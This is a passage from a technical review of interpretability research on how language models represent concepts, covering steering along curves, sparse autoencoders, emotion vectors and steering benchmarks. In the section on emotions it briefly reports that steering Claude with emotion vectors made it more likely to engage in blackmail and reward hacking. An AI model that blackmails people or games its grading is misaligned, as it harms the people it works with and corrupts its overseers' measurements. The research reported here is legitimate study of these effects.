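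The curve is a function s(u) that turns a position u along the week into an activation. Let Monday's centre be c₀ = s(u₀) and Thursday's c₁ = s(u₁). As t goes from 0 to 1, the straight path and the curved path are

(1 − t)c₀ + tc₁ and s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁).

The first averages two activations, while the second averages two positions in the week and then looks up the activation at the resulting position, so it passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

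Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve, the *behaviour curve*, to the model's outputs. They treated each output as eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else, and took the square root of each probability so that ordinary distance would be a sensible measure of how much two distributions differ. The curve passes through the average output for each answer. They then steered along both kinds of path in 50 steps, using 16 questions, and averaged the outputs.

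On the curved path, probability moved steadily from each day to the next. On the straight path it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes overtook every day. To put a number on this, Wurgaft and colleagues took the output p at each step, found the closest distribution q on the behaviour curve, and added up −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when p and q are the same. They also tested whether distances between activations match distances along the behaviour curve:

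| Task | Departure from behaviour curve: curved path | Straight path | Correlation with behaviour distances: along activation curve | In a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The jumps would not occur if the model read the day from the angle on a flat circle. Perhaps each day also has its own direction outside the circle's plane. The activation halfway from Monday to Thursday would then contain half of Monday's extra component, half of Thursday's and none of Tuesday's. If the model scores each day by a dot product with that day's centre, Monday and Thursday score higher than Tuesday and Wednesday at the midpoint once these components are longer than about 0.55 of the circle's radius. The correlations fit this explanation. For points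 spread evenly around a flat circle, straight-line distances would correlate with distances along the circle at about 0.98, so the 0.89 for weekdays suggests that the curve also bends out of its plane.

The comparison may make the straight path look worse than it is. On the curved path, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced each question's activation only along the 64 chosen directions and kept the rest. On the straight path, they replaced the whole activation. Some of the damage may come from replacing the rest of the activation rather than from leaving the curve. Testing a straight path within the same 64 directions would show how much.

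The departure score also doesn't detect the jumps. An output that flipped from pure Monday to pure Thursday in a single step would stay close to the behaviour curve throughout and score almost perfectly. If the weekday scores are sums over 50 steps, as the appendix describes, the average overlap Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) was about 98 per cent on the straight path and 99 per cent on the curved one. The difference is larger for ages, at about 76 per cent against 90.

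Wurgaft and colleagues describe the match between distances as an approximate *isometry*, meaning that the two curves have the same shape up to scale when measured along their length. The correlations of 0.999 are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because most of the agreement comes from both curves passing through the same 91 ages in the same order. The distance from age 20 to age 60 is the sum of 40 small gaps on either curve, so the two sets of distances would correlate strongly even if the individual gaps were unrelated, provided that neither curve's gaps were very uneven.

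Wurgaft and colleagues ran a better test in the opposite direction. They chose a path along the behaviour curve and, starting from a straight line, searched for activations that would produce those outputs. The resulting paths bent towards the activation curve. On a measure where 1 means lying exactly on that curve, they scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, while straight lines scored between 0.23 and 0.42. The search did not use the activation curve, so this is good evidence that the curve matters for the output, at least four layers before the end.

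The method also extends to surfaces. In one task, the model reads a long random walk over 25 unrelated words arranged in a hidden 5 × 5 grid and must predict which word can come next. After enough steps, its activations form a curved sheet with the layout of the grid. Steering along one axis of the sheet changed the row and left the column almost unchanged, while steering along straight paths again caused jumps.

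### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A curve through the seven weekday centres includes points that no prompt produced. Engels and colleagues had some evidence that these points are meaningful. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether such points are meaningful in Llama 3.1 8B and found little evidence that they are.

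They first repeated the steering at layer 2 instead of layer 28, on the token that names the day. The output now changed in steps, barely moving near each day and then changing quickly on the way to the next. Moving along the circle affected later layers less than a third as much near the days as between them. The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues observed seem to depend on steering just before the output, where few layers remain to turn a gradual change into a sudden one.

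Then they looked for inputs that would fill the gaps:

- **Time of day.** Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, when neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases like "very rainy" shifted it about as much. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. An equally large push away from the circle, in the direction that distinguishes late from early, changed it by one to two hours.
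- **Uncertainty.** For sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Wednesday, her flight leaves", most activations stayed at the angle of one of the two days. As the sentence became more even-handed, they moved towards the centre, by 21 to 27 per cent at an even split.
- **Ordinary text.** In 32,799 excerpts from the web, activations for the same day were widely scattered. But when Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven days into the same excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven, the scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, leaving seven separate clusters.

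Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle. This is convincing for sentences that mention a weekday, but less clear for weekday arithmetic, where the activation at layer 28 encodes the answer. If Llama splits its probability between Thursday and Friday, its activation might lie between the two centres, and the tests on ordinary text don't cover that case. The step-like response is also much weaker in GPT-2 XL, where moving along the circle had only 1.34 times as much effect between the days as at the days themselves.

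### MAxBench: covering all the values of a concept

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compares single vectors, flat subspaces and curves on six concepts with many values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. Each method first produces a candidate shape for the concept in latent space. A flat subspace consists of all points b + Lq, where b is an offset (usually the average activation for the concept), the columns of L are a few directions, and q holds the coordinates along them. The test then draws a random point from the shape and moves the activation part of the way towards it while the model answers an unrelated instruction. Shafran and colleagues moved activations towards the centres of their regions in the same way.

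If the shape is right, the answers should mention the concept, and between them they should cover all its values. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. The *diversity score* uses the entropy of the values that appear. For days, if pₖ is the share of mentions that go to day k, it is

D = −2 Σ pₖ log pₖ / log 7.

It is 2 if all seven days appear equally often, 0.71 if only Monday and Tuesday appear, equally often, and 0 if only Monday appears. For concepts with categories, such as mammals and birds, half the score comes from the categories. The MAxBench score is the harmonic mean of the four ratings, so one low rating lowers it sharply.

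These are the scores for days on the three larger models:

| Method | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| Difference in means, one vector | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Flat subspaces (five methods) | 1.76–1.84 | 1.75–1.81 | 1.70–1.72 |
| Curve through all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Curve with some days withheld | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |

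The curve through all seven days performed best on Gemma, but on Llama it did worse than every flat subspace. It also had an advantage, because some of the days were withheld from the other methods. When the same restriction applied to the curve, it was no better than the best flat subspace on any of the three models.

This makes sense given what MAxBench measures. If the days lie on a circle, a plane through its centre contains the whole circle, and random points in that plane are equally likely to lie at any angle. That is enough to produce all seven days. A user who wants Wednesday needs to know where it lies in the plane, but MAxBench does not test whether a method can produce a chosen day.

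The single vector's low scores are weaker evidence about directions than they seem. Averaged over all six concepts, its answers were nearly as diverse as those from flat subspaces (1.34 against 1.35 to 1.41 on Gemma-3-27B, for example), but they expressed the concept much less clearly (0.75 against 1.18 to 1.34). One likely reason is that the single vector has no offset. The sampling rule takes random multiples of the vector centred on zero, so about half of the points lie in the direction *away* from the concept, which is not how people normally steer.

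Appapogu and colleagues found that flat subspaces also lost much of their advantage without the offset. On Gemma-3-1B, random points scattered in all directions around the concept's average activation scored 1.39 over the six concepts, ahead of the single vector at 1.04 and not far behind the subspaces at 1.54 to 1.59. On the other three models such points did badly, so there the directions matter as well as the offset. With the usual way of steering, adding the vector to the activation, the answers kept returning to a few values of the concept.

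### When a straight vector is enough

The straight and curved paths from Monday to Thursday start and end at the same points, so someone who wants the model to treat Monday as Thursday can add the full difference in means between the two days without following the curve. The web excerpts suggest that this vector should carry over from one context to another, because the context mostly shifts all seven days together and leaves the differences between them unchanged. No single vector works for every pair of days, but the seven means are enough to compute all 42 differences.

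For a binary contrast the curve adds nothing, since two centres give no information about how the path between them bends. It also adds little for short steps. On a curve with curvature κ (one divided by the radius, for a circle), the midpoint of a straight step misses the curve by about

κs²/8,

where s is the length of the step along the curve. Halving the step therefore reduces the error to a quarter. From Monday to Tuesday, the straight path's midpoint is still at 0.90 of the radius, compared with 0.62 from Monday to Wednesday and 0.22 from Monday to Thursday.

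*Curveball Steering* (2026) reports the same pattern on artificial data with adjustable curvature. Straight steering did well on gently curved surfaces but failed badly beyond a curvature of about 8, and at any curvature its disadvantage grew with the steering strength. This suggests trying weaker steering before switching to a more complicated method, although the experiment did not measure how strongly real concepts curve.

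Curves have the best chance of paying off when the values in between are real and the user wants to stop at one of them. Wurgaft and colleagues have one clear example, a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. The car's position is continuous, and the activations for the left wall and for the goal on the right happen to be close together, so the curve nearly closes. Straight-line distance between activations is then almost useless as a guide to position, with a correlation of 0.06. When they steered along the straight path, the decoded picture showed a blurred car that suddenly appeared at its destination. Along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill. (The correlation of 0.99 for distances along the curve means less here, because they computed the network's "behaviour" from distances between activations. The pictures are independent evidence.)

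Fitting such a curve requires examples labelled with values that have a known order. For this reason, Appapogu and colleagues could not apply the method to animals or countries. Wurgaft and colleagues leave refusal and sycophancy to future work, and it isn't obvious what the ordered values would be for either.

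## Sparse autoencoders on data that break both assumptions

A sparse autoencoder needs only activations, whereas probes, differences in means and fitted curves also need labels. It produces thousands of candidate concept vectors at once, and researchers then look at the inputs that activate each one to work out what it might stand for.

The autoencoder is a small network with two parts. The *encoder* turns an activation h into a list of numbers z, usually several times as long as h, and the *decoder* rebuilds h from this list:

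z = g(Wh + b), ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c.

Each number zᵢ belongs to one *unit*, and dᵢ is that unit's dictionary direction. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λR(z),

where R(z) grows with the number or size of the non-zero entries. (Some encoders fix the number of non-zero entries instead.) The network therefore has to rebuild each activation from a few directions, and the hope is that these directions correspond to concepts. In language models, researchers have found units for the Golden Gate Bridge and for Hebrew script.

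Each unit has two vectors, which may point in different directions. The vector wᵢ, row i of W, acts like a probe and determines when the unit is active. Researchers add dᵢ to steer the model.

### Each encoder assumes a shape

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that the function g limits which concepts a unit can detect. They describe g as a projection, which replaces the scores v = Wh + b with the closest point in some allowed set. For v = (3, 1, −2), the three common encoders work like this:

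- **ReLU** allows any list without negative numbers, which gives (3, 1, 0).
- **TopK** also limits the list to k non-zero numbers. With k = 1, the result is (3, 0, 0).
- **JumpReLU** keeps only scores above a learned threshold. With a threshold of 2, the result is again (3, 0, 0). (This one combines ReLU with a projection onto lists of zeros and ones.)

A ReLU unit is active where wᵢ · h + bᵢ > 0, which is one side of a hyperplane, and JumpReLU only shifts the hyperplane. Such a unit can match a concept exactly only if the concept is linearly separable from all the other data at once, not just from each other concept individually.

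In a TopK autoencoder, a unit with a positive score stays inactive if k others score higher, so the region where it is active can have a more complicated shape than a half-space. If the offsets b are zero, doubling h doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so which units are active depends only on the direction of h. TopK also uses the same number of units for every input, however complicated the concept.

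These limits apply to single units. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* proves a weaker condition for a group of ReLU units that counts as detecting a concept only when all its units are active. Roughly, the condition is that no activation without the concept lies in the convex hull of the activations with it. Lukewarm water meets this condition, because one unit can be active for everything warmer than cold and another for everything cooler than hot.

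The four animals also meet it if their clusters are tight. The difference x − y is 0 for tigers and zebras, 2 for lions and −2 for cows. So if one unit is active when x − y < 1 and another when x − y > −1, only striped animals activate both. Someone who inspected the units one at a time would find one for "not a lion" and one for "not a cow", but none for stripes.

### Two properties and a new encoder

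Hindupur and colleagues chose two properties, and none of the usual encoders allows for both. *Nonlinear separability* means that only a boundary that is not a hyperplane can separate a concept from the rest. *Heterogeneity* means that concepts differ in intrinsic dimension, so some need many more coordinates than others.

Heterogeneity in this sense is a difference in dimension between concepts, which is narrower than a failure of homogeneity. A concept with 30 dimensions may still form one compact cluster that a difference in means points to well. The digit 7 could also have the same dimension as every other digit even if crossed and uncrossed 7s formed two distant clusters.

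Their own encoder, SpaDE, uses distances instead of dot products. Each unit has a *prototype* wᵢ, a point in latent space, and

z = sparsemax(−β‖h − w₁‖², −β‖h − w₂‖², …),

where sparsemax is the projection onto lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. Suppose that temperature runs from 0 (cold) to 2 (hot), with prototypes at 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1. At a temperature of 0.75 the scores are about −0.56, −0.06 and −1.56, and sparsemax turns them into (0.25, 0.75, 0). The lukewarm unit is active only between 0 and 2, with its peak at 1, which is impossible for a single ReLU unit. The number of active units can also vary from input to input, so SpaDE can use more of them for concepts with more dimensions.

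### Artificial clusters

Hindupur and colleagues tested separability on Gaussian clusters in two dimensions, placing some near the origin, where no line could separate them from the others. They scored each unit by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the unit's active inputs that show the concept) and recall (the share of the concept's inputs that activate the unit). ReLU and JumpReLU units reached 1 for an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 for an inner one, the score of a unit that is active on the whole cluster and on two others of the same size. TopK did rather poorly on both, although its best unit picked out the outer cluster well. SpaDE reached 1 on both.

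This shows that the failure can happen, but hyperplanes have much less room in two dimensions than in a layer with thousands.

The heterogeneity test used five clusters in 128 dimensions, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. This is roughly as expected, since eight fixed directions capture only about 6 per cent of the variance of a cluster that spreads evenly over 126. The other three encoders used more units for the larger clusters and reached 80 per cent for nearly all of them. The problem is specific to a fixed k, so BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active units, should largely avoid it.

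None of the five clusters is split into pieces or lies on a curve, so the experiment tests whether an autoencoder can reconstruct a concept with many dimensions, not whether one vector can stand for it.

### Separable classes that the units miss

Hindupur and colleagues also trained all four kinds of autoencoder on activations from two real networks. One was a small transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, with parts of speech as the concepts. SpaDE's best units had an F1 of 1, while those of ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. The other was DINOv2, an image model, which was given photographs from Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. SpaDE had the best units for every class, with perfect scores for tench (a fish), English springers, French horns and petrol pumps. ReLU and JumpReLU did better on some classes than on others, which Hindupur and colleagues interpret as a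 sign that some classes are more linearly separable than others.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* tests pairwise and one-against-the-rest separability without using an autoencoder. It fits linear support vector machines with a very heavy penalty on errors, and a pair of concepts counts as separable if the hyperplane makes no errors.

The linear classifiers fit to activations from the later DINOv3 on Imagenette had an F1 of about 0.998 on the examples used to fit them. Tench was the easiest class to separate from the other nine, with an error of about 1 in 100,000. One-against-the-rest separability is the stricter condition, and it nearly holds here, so pairwise separability can hardly be much more common. However, these ten classes are easy to tell apart, and the gap could be larger for finer categories.

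The sparse autoencoders did considerably worse on the same classes. Even the best combinations of units had an F1 of only 0.897 for TopK and 0.752 for ReLU. The comparison is uneven because only the support vector machine had labels during training. But it shows that a low score for ReLU units is not good evidence that a class isn't linearly separable, since a separating hyperplane may exist even if minimizing the training loss doesn't lead any unit to learn it.

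SpaDE's perfect score for tench therefore probably doesn't depend on nonlinear boundaries. (The two experiments are not quite comparable, since Hindupur and colleagues used 261 activations per photograph, many of them for small patches of the image, and a patch of background may say little about the class.)

The same gap appears in a language model. The 26 concepts were the first letters of 168,964 tokens from the vocabulary of Gemma-2-2B. A linear probe at layer 12 predicted the first letter of held-out tokens with 95.8 per cent accuracy. Thirty-six sparse autoencoders for this layer were then searched for units that matched the letters. Among the units active on at least 70 per cent of a letter's tokens, the most selective one counted as a match if at least 70 per cent of the tokens that activated it began with that letter.

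Only 5 per cent of the 936 combinations of autoencoder and letter gave a match (9 per cent for TopK and 2 per cent for ReLU). In 55 per cent, the unit was active on nearly all the tokens beginning with the letter, but its total number of active tokens was about 2.7 times the number beginning with that letter. Many of the extra tokens had the letter in second position, and the unit for b was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". A researcher who looked only at words beginning with b would have thought this unit an excellent match.

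Units can also miss part of a concept. In one TopK autoencoder, the unit for the letter s was inactive on "stasis" and "STOR", where a unit for "st" anywhere in the token was active instead. Researchers call this *feature absorption*. With k = 20, when a more specific unit was active and the letter's own unit was not, the letter's unit still had a positive score in 85 to 96 per cent of cases. In those cases the activation was on the correct side of the unit's hyperplane, and the unit was inactive because 20 other units scored higher.

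### Curves in pieces

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a sparse autoencoder can rebuild a curved concept. In *capture*, a small group of units is active for all values of the concept, and their directions span the space that contains the curve. In *tiling*, different units cover different parts of the curve. For weekdays, tiling might give one unit per day. Since zᵢ can't be negative, two directions reach only the wedge between them, so a full circle around the origin needs at least three.

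Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 64 to 256 active units per activation. To reconstruct a concept well, all five needed many more units than the concept's curve had dimensions, and these units overlapped and partly duplicated one another. For calendar years, some units were active for years that shared a last digit, while others carried information about the decade. For weekdays, the areas covered by different units had the shapes that Hindupur and colleagues' argument predicts, bounded by angle for TopK and by straight cuts for the standard ReLU encoder.

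Tiling can be appropriate. Gupta and colleagues found that weekdays in ordinary text form seven separate clusters, so one unit per day would be a fair description of them. Tiling makes less sense for temperature, because we learn little about the whole scale from a unit that covers one narrow range.

To recover a whole curve, researchers have to decide which units belong together. The directions alone may not help, because units for Monday and Thursday can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead use an Ising model, borrowed from physics, for which units are active at the same time. With sᵢ = 1 for an active unit and −1 for an inactive one,

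p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ aᵢsᵢ).

The numbers aᵢ account for how often each unit is active overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two units tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, as units for different days would. A large positive or negative Jᵢⱼ can indicate that the two units belong to the same curve.

In a small test on colours, days and temperature, with three units per concept, these links grouped the units correctly. A simpler measure of joint activity also did, but cosine similarity between dictionary directions did not. When applied to a whole autoencoder, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group for measurement uncertainty in scientific writing, which nobody had been looking for.

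### One dictionary direction as a concept

A unit that is active on many examples of a concept may respond to something broader, cover only part of the concept, or detect it only in combination with other units. Researchers should measure both precision and recall on ordinary data before they name a dictionary direction after a concept. Low precision or recall doesn't show that the concept lacks a good vector, since a linear probe for the same letter or class may do very well.

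F1 is also weak evidence about steering, because it depends on the encoder, which determines when a unit is active, while steering uses dᵢ from the decoder. A unit that misses half of the words beginning with s could still have a direction that makes the model produce such words. SpaDE's perfect scores therefore don't show that its dictionary would steer better. Its weights sum to one, so it rebuilds each activation as a weighted average of dictionary entries, which makes the entries more like points than directions. It might be better to move activations *towards* an entry, as Shafran and colleagues did with the centres of their regions.

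Bhalla and colleagues did steer Llama, but between average activations, such as those for Wednesday and Thursday, and the output changed smoothly. They suggest that steering with a single unit often fails because it pushes the activation off the curve. They did not test this explanation, and the weekday circle shows that leaving the curve need not make steering fail. Suppose a unit's direction points from the centre to Thursday, and we add it to Monday's activation. At strength 1, the result lies halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday in angle, at 0.45 of the normal radius. At strength 2, it is closest in angle to Thursday, at 1.18 times the radius. If later layers depend mainly on the angle, as Engels and colleagues found in Mistral, steering at strength 2 should work even though the result is off the circle. To test whether distance from the curve matters, we could steer with the same unit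 at several strengths and compare the output with that from Thursday's average activation.

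## Emotions and other concepts that a single vector does steer

Steering with one constant vector often works, and the most extensive evidence for this concerns emotions. In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic identified 171 directions in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, each for one emotion concept, such as curiosity or desperation. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), van der Ben, Baur and colleagues rebuilt such vectors in two smaller models. They report that steering with Sofroniew and colleagues' vectors changed Claude's preferences and made it more likely to engage in blackmail and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is graded). *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) reports that the directions also tracked how pleasant or unpleasant a conversation was,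 and adds that Anthropic does not claim that Claude feels anything.

### 171 emotions

To build the vectors, van der Ben and colleagues had a language model write nine short stories for each emotion, in which characters feel the emotion but the text never names it. It also wrote 40 neutral stories. Each vector then takes two steps:

1. Average the activations over all tokens of the nine stories, which gives a vector u.
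2. Find the main directions p₁, …, p_K in which the neutral stories vary, enough of them to explain half of that variance, and remove them from u:

v = u − Σ (u · pₖ) pₖ.

The second step is meant to remove differences in style and subject unrelated to emotion. Unlike the difference in means, it doesn't subtract an average, so all 171 vectors probably still share a large component that represents only "this is a story". That component cancels when we compare emotions with one another, but steering with v also adds it.

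Next, they looked for the directions in which the 171 vectors differ most and compared these with human ratings. The first direction lined up with *valence*, or how pleasant an emotion is. At the best layer, the correlation was 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B and 0.76 in Apertus-8B, close to the 0.81 reported for Claude. The second direction lined up less well with *arousal*, or how agitated an emotion is. The correlation was 0.66 in Claude but at most 0.45 in the smaller models, and it never exceeded 0.21 when Apertus wrote the stories. The vectors therefore depend on the source of the stories as well as on the model.

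In Gemma, the valence correlation collapsed around layer 18, although the overall arrangement of the emotions hardly changed from layer to layer. The emotions may have begun to differ more in some other respect, making valence the second or third largest difference between them instead of the largest. Predicting valence from many directions at once would avoid this problem. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) does this with ridge regression on vectors from 211,225 labelled texts, and finds the emotions arranged in a circle in the valence–arousal plane.

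Weekdays also lie on a circle, but no single step works for all seven days. Emotions are easier to steer, partly because steering usually starts from neutral text, whose activations are near the centre. If joy is at (1, 0) and sadness at (−1, 0), adding the joy vector (1, 0) to a neutral activation at (0, 0) gives joy without passing near any other emotion. But adding the same vector to a sad activation only makes it neutral, and reaching joy takes twice the strength. An experiment that steers only neutral prompts would not reveal this.

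*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* raises an objection about homogeneity. Claude's uniform representations of emotions seem to conflict with neuroscientists' finding that a human emotion has variable neural signatures. But the uniformity may come from the method. Averaging over stories yields one vector per emotion, whether the stories' activations are nearly identical or fall into several distant clusters. If some of the fear stories are about bears and others about public speaking, computing a separate vector for each kind and comparing the two would show whether the model represents fear as uniformly as the single vector suggests.

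Steering experiments also need good controls, since any large enough push will change what a model writes. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) builds one vector for valence and adds it at the middle layer as

dρR · v/‖v‖,

where R is the typical length of the model's activations, d is the dose, and ρ is the strongest setting at which the text stays coherent and its valence detectably shifts. Random directions at right angles to each other serve as controls. They can rule out the possibility that any push of the same size would do, but they can't show that an effect is specific to one emotion. If steering with "desperate" makes blackmail more common, a vector for another unpleasant, agitated emotion would be a more demanding control, because the two share most of their valence and arousal.

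### From a nonlinear classifier to one vector

Emotions are a fairly narrow family of concepts. In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of 512 concepts in several language and vision-language models. A later version of their study appeared in *Science* in February 2026. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* lists the five classes of concepts: fears (of marriage, or of buttons), experts, moods, fondness for a place such as Boston, and personas such as Ada Lovelace.

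Their method for finding the vectors, the *Recursive Feature Machine*, starts from a nonlinear classifier. In its usual form, it works like this:

1. Fit a smooth function f that predicts from an activation h whether the concept is present. The fit uses a kernel, as in Crabbé and van der Schaar's regions, but measures the distance between h and h′ as √((h − h′)ᵀM(h − h′)). At first M is the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance.
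2. Replace M with the *average gradient outer product*, M = (1/N) Σ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ, over the N training activations. Distances now count for more in directions where the prediction changes quickly.
3. Repeat both steps a few times.
4. Use the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue as the concept vector.

This eigenvector is the unit vector v that maximizes the average of (∇f(hᵢ) · v)², so it is the direction to which the prediction is most sensitive overall. For a linear function f(h) = w · h, the gradient is w everywhere, M is wwᵀ, and the method returns the direction of w. For a nonlinear f, the gradient varies with h, and the eigenvector is a compromise among the gradients at the different points hᵢ.

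The four-animal example is a case where no compromise exists. If f is the concept density from that example, its gradient is about (0.036, 0.036) at the tigers, (−0.036, −0.036) at the zebras, (−0.036, 0.036) at the lions and (0.036, −0.036) at the cows. Averaging the four outer products gives a multiple of the identity matrix. Every direction then has the same eigenvalue, so the choice of vector is arbitrary, even though the classifier recognises stripes perfectly.

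It would therefore be useful to report the largest eigenvalue's share of the total with each vector. A share near 1 means that the classifier depends almost entirely on one direction, but steering can still fail. For a classifier of lukewarm water, the gradient points toward higher temperatures when the water is cold and toward lower temperatures when it is hot. The share is 1 because a gradient and its negative have the same outer product, but cold and hot water need to be pushed in opposite directions.

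To steer the model, researchers then add εv to the activation of every token, with a separate v for each layer. They often steer nearly all layers, so "one vector" can mean about thirty vectors in an 8-billion-parameter model, though each layer's vector is the same for every input.

Beaglehole and colleagues report that newer and larger models were easier to steer, and that vectors for a concept carried over between human languages. Their detectors for hallucinations and toxic text, built from the concept representations, were more accurate than language models that judged the output directly. In an example from MIT News, a vision-language model steered with the "conspiracy theorist" vector was asked about the "Blue Marble" photograph of the Earth from Apollo 17, and it answered as a conspiracy theorist would.

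### Which token to learn from

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested the same 512 concepts on Llama-3.1-8B. They found that success depended heavily on which of the prompt's final tokens they took activations from, a choice that many studies barely discuss. Each prompt ends with a short header that marks the start of the model's turn: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a line break. The table gives the percentage of concepts they steered successfully with Recursive Feature Machines when they took activations from different tokens in this header.

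| Class | Opening marker | Closing marker | Token chosen by attention, layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5 | 10.3 | 72.7 |
| Places | 76.7 | 20.0 | 77.9 |
| Personas | 46.4 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Experts | 36.3 | 54.7 | 78.6 |
| Moods | 72.5 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Average | 61.3 | 49.3 | 78.2 |

Beaglehole and colleagues had used the closing marker. Someone who tried only that marker might have concluded that fears have no good steering vector, although three-quarters of them do. The pattern was similar for the difference in means and for probes, so the nonlinear method isn't the cause. A vector's failure to steer is therefore weak evidence that a concept is inhomogeneous.

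For the last column, the activations at each layer come from the token that attends most to the part of the prompt that introduces the concept. Much of this method's advantage comes from avoiding the wrong marker, since choosing the better of the two markers for each class with hindsight gives an average of 73.5 per cent. Davarmanesh and colleagues then trained the vector to predict how strongly the token attends to that part of the prompt, instead of a yes or no, and steered only layers where this attention was significantly high. With both changes, about 95 per cent of the concepts were steerable.

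The same instruction may evoke a concept strongly in one prompt and hardly at all in another. A yes-or-no label treats the two prompts alike, whereas training on the amount of attention accounts for this kind of variation. A single vector per layer can still represent such a concept well if the concept's activations differ mainly in how far they lie along the vector.

The data also make homogeneity easier to achieve. In the training prompts for fear of marriage, every positive example begins with the same instruction to personify someone who is afraid of marriage, and the negative examples lack it. The vector captures this instruction's effect on the activations, which may well be uniform even if letters and novels by people who dread marriage would occupy many different places in latent space. The high success rates are good evidence that one vector can replace an instruction, but they don't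 test whether the same vector would detect the fear in text without such an instruction.

### AxBench

If these vectors replace an instruction, the natural comparison is with the instruction itself. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two, along with a dozen other methods, on 500 concepts in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Each concept had 72 texts that contained it and 72 that did not.

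The detection test uses new texts, some of them deliberately misleading: for a concept about riverbanks, say, they might include a text about banks that lend money. The steering test scores answers to unrelated instructions as MAxBench does, but without the rating for diversity, which leaves three ratings: concept, fluency and following the instruction. These are the averages over two layers of each model:

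| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder unit | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder unit, chosen using the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The difference in means has the highest detection score, though its lead over the linear probe and ReFT-r1 isn't statistically significant. All the detection scores are less impressive next to the last row, where a classifier that only counts words, without access to the network's activations, reaches 0.914. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to write the texts with the concept, while most of the texts without it came from Gemma. A detector could therefore do well partly by telling the two models' writing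 apart. A vector that had learned this difference would also be less efficient for steering, because part of its length would point along that difference instead of the concept.

How well a vector detects a concept is a poor guide here to how well it steers. The probe and the difference in means detect concepts equally well, but the probe's steering score is less than half that of the difference in means. Choosing autoencoder units by how well they detect the concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. In each model, the difference in means scored roughly twice as high for steering at the earlier of the two layers as at the later one, while detection differed by no more than 0.034.

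A steering score of 0.239 could come from a strong effect on a few answers as well as from a faint effect on all of them. The harmonic mean is zero if any of the three ratings is zero, so full marks on 12 per cent of the answers and zero on the rest would give the same average. Stronger steering also made every method worse at following the instruction, so a vector can score low because the steering is too strong as well as because it doesn't express the concept.

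The most useful row for judging homogeneity is ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced. At test time it adds a multiple of one unit vector to the activations, as the difference in means does. Only the training differs. Training adjusts the vector so that the model becomes more likely to produce texts with the concept, in proportion to how strongly the vector detects the concept. ReFT-r1 scored 0.543, more than twice the score of the difference in means. So for many of these concepts, the difference in means scored low because it was a poor choice of vector, and a better single vector existed. But training on the output doesn't guarantee a good vector, since a simpler method that learned one directly from the same texts scored only 0.026.

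Prompting still beat every vector, and by a wider margin on the larger model. Its score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for the difference-in-means vector stayed at 0.24. This seems to conflict with Beaglehole and colleagues' finding that larger models are more steerable. The choice of concepts may explain the discrepancy. Wu and colleagues took theirs from automatic labels of autoencoder units, which often describe single words, and moods and personas may be easier to steer.

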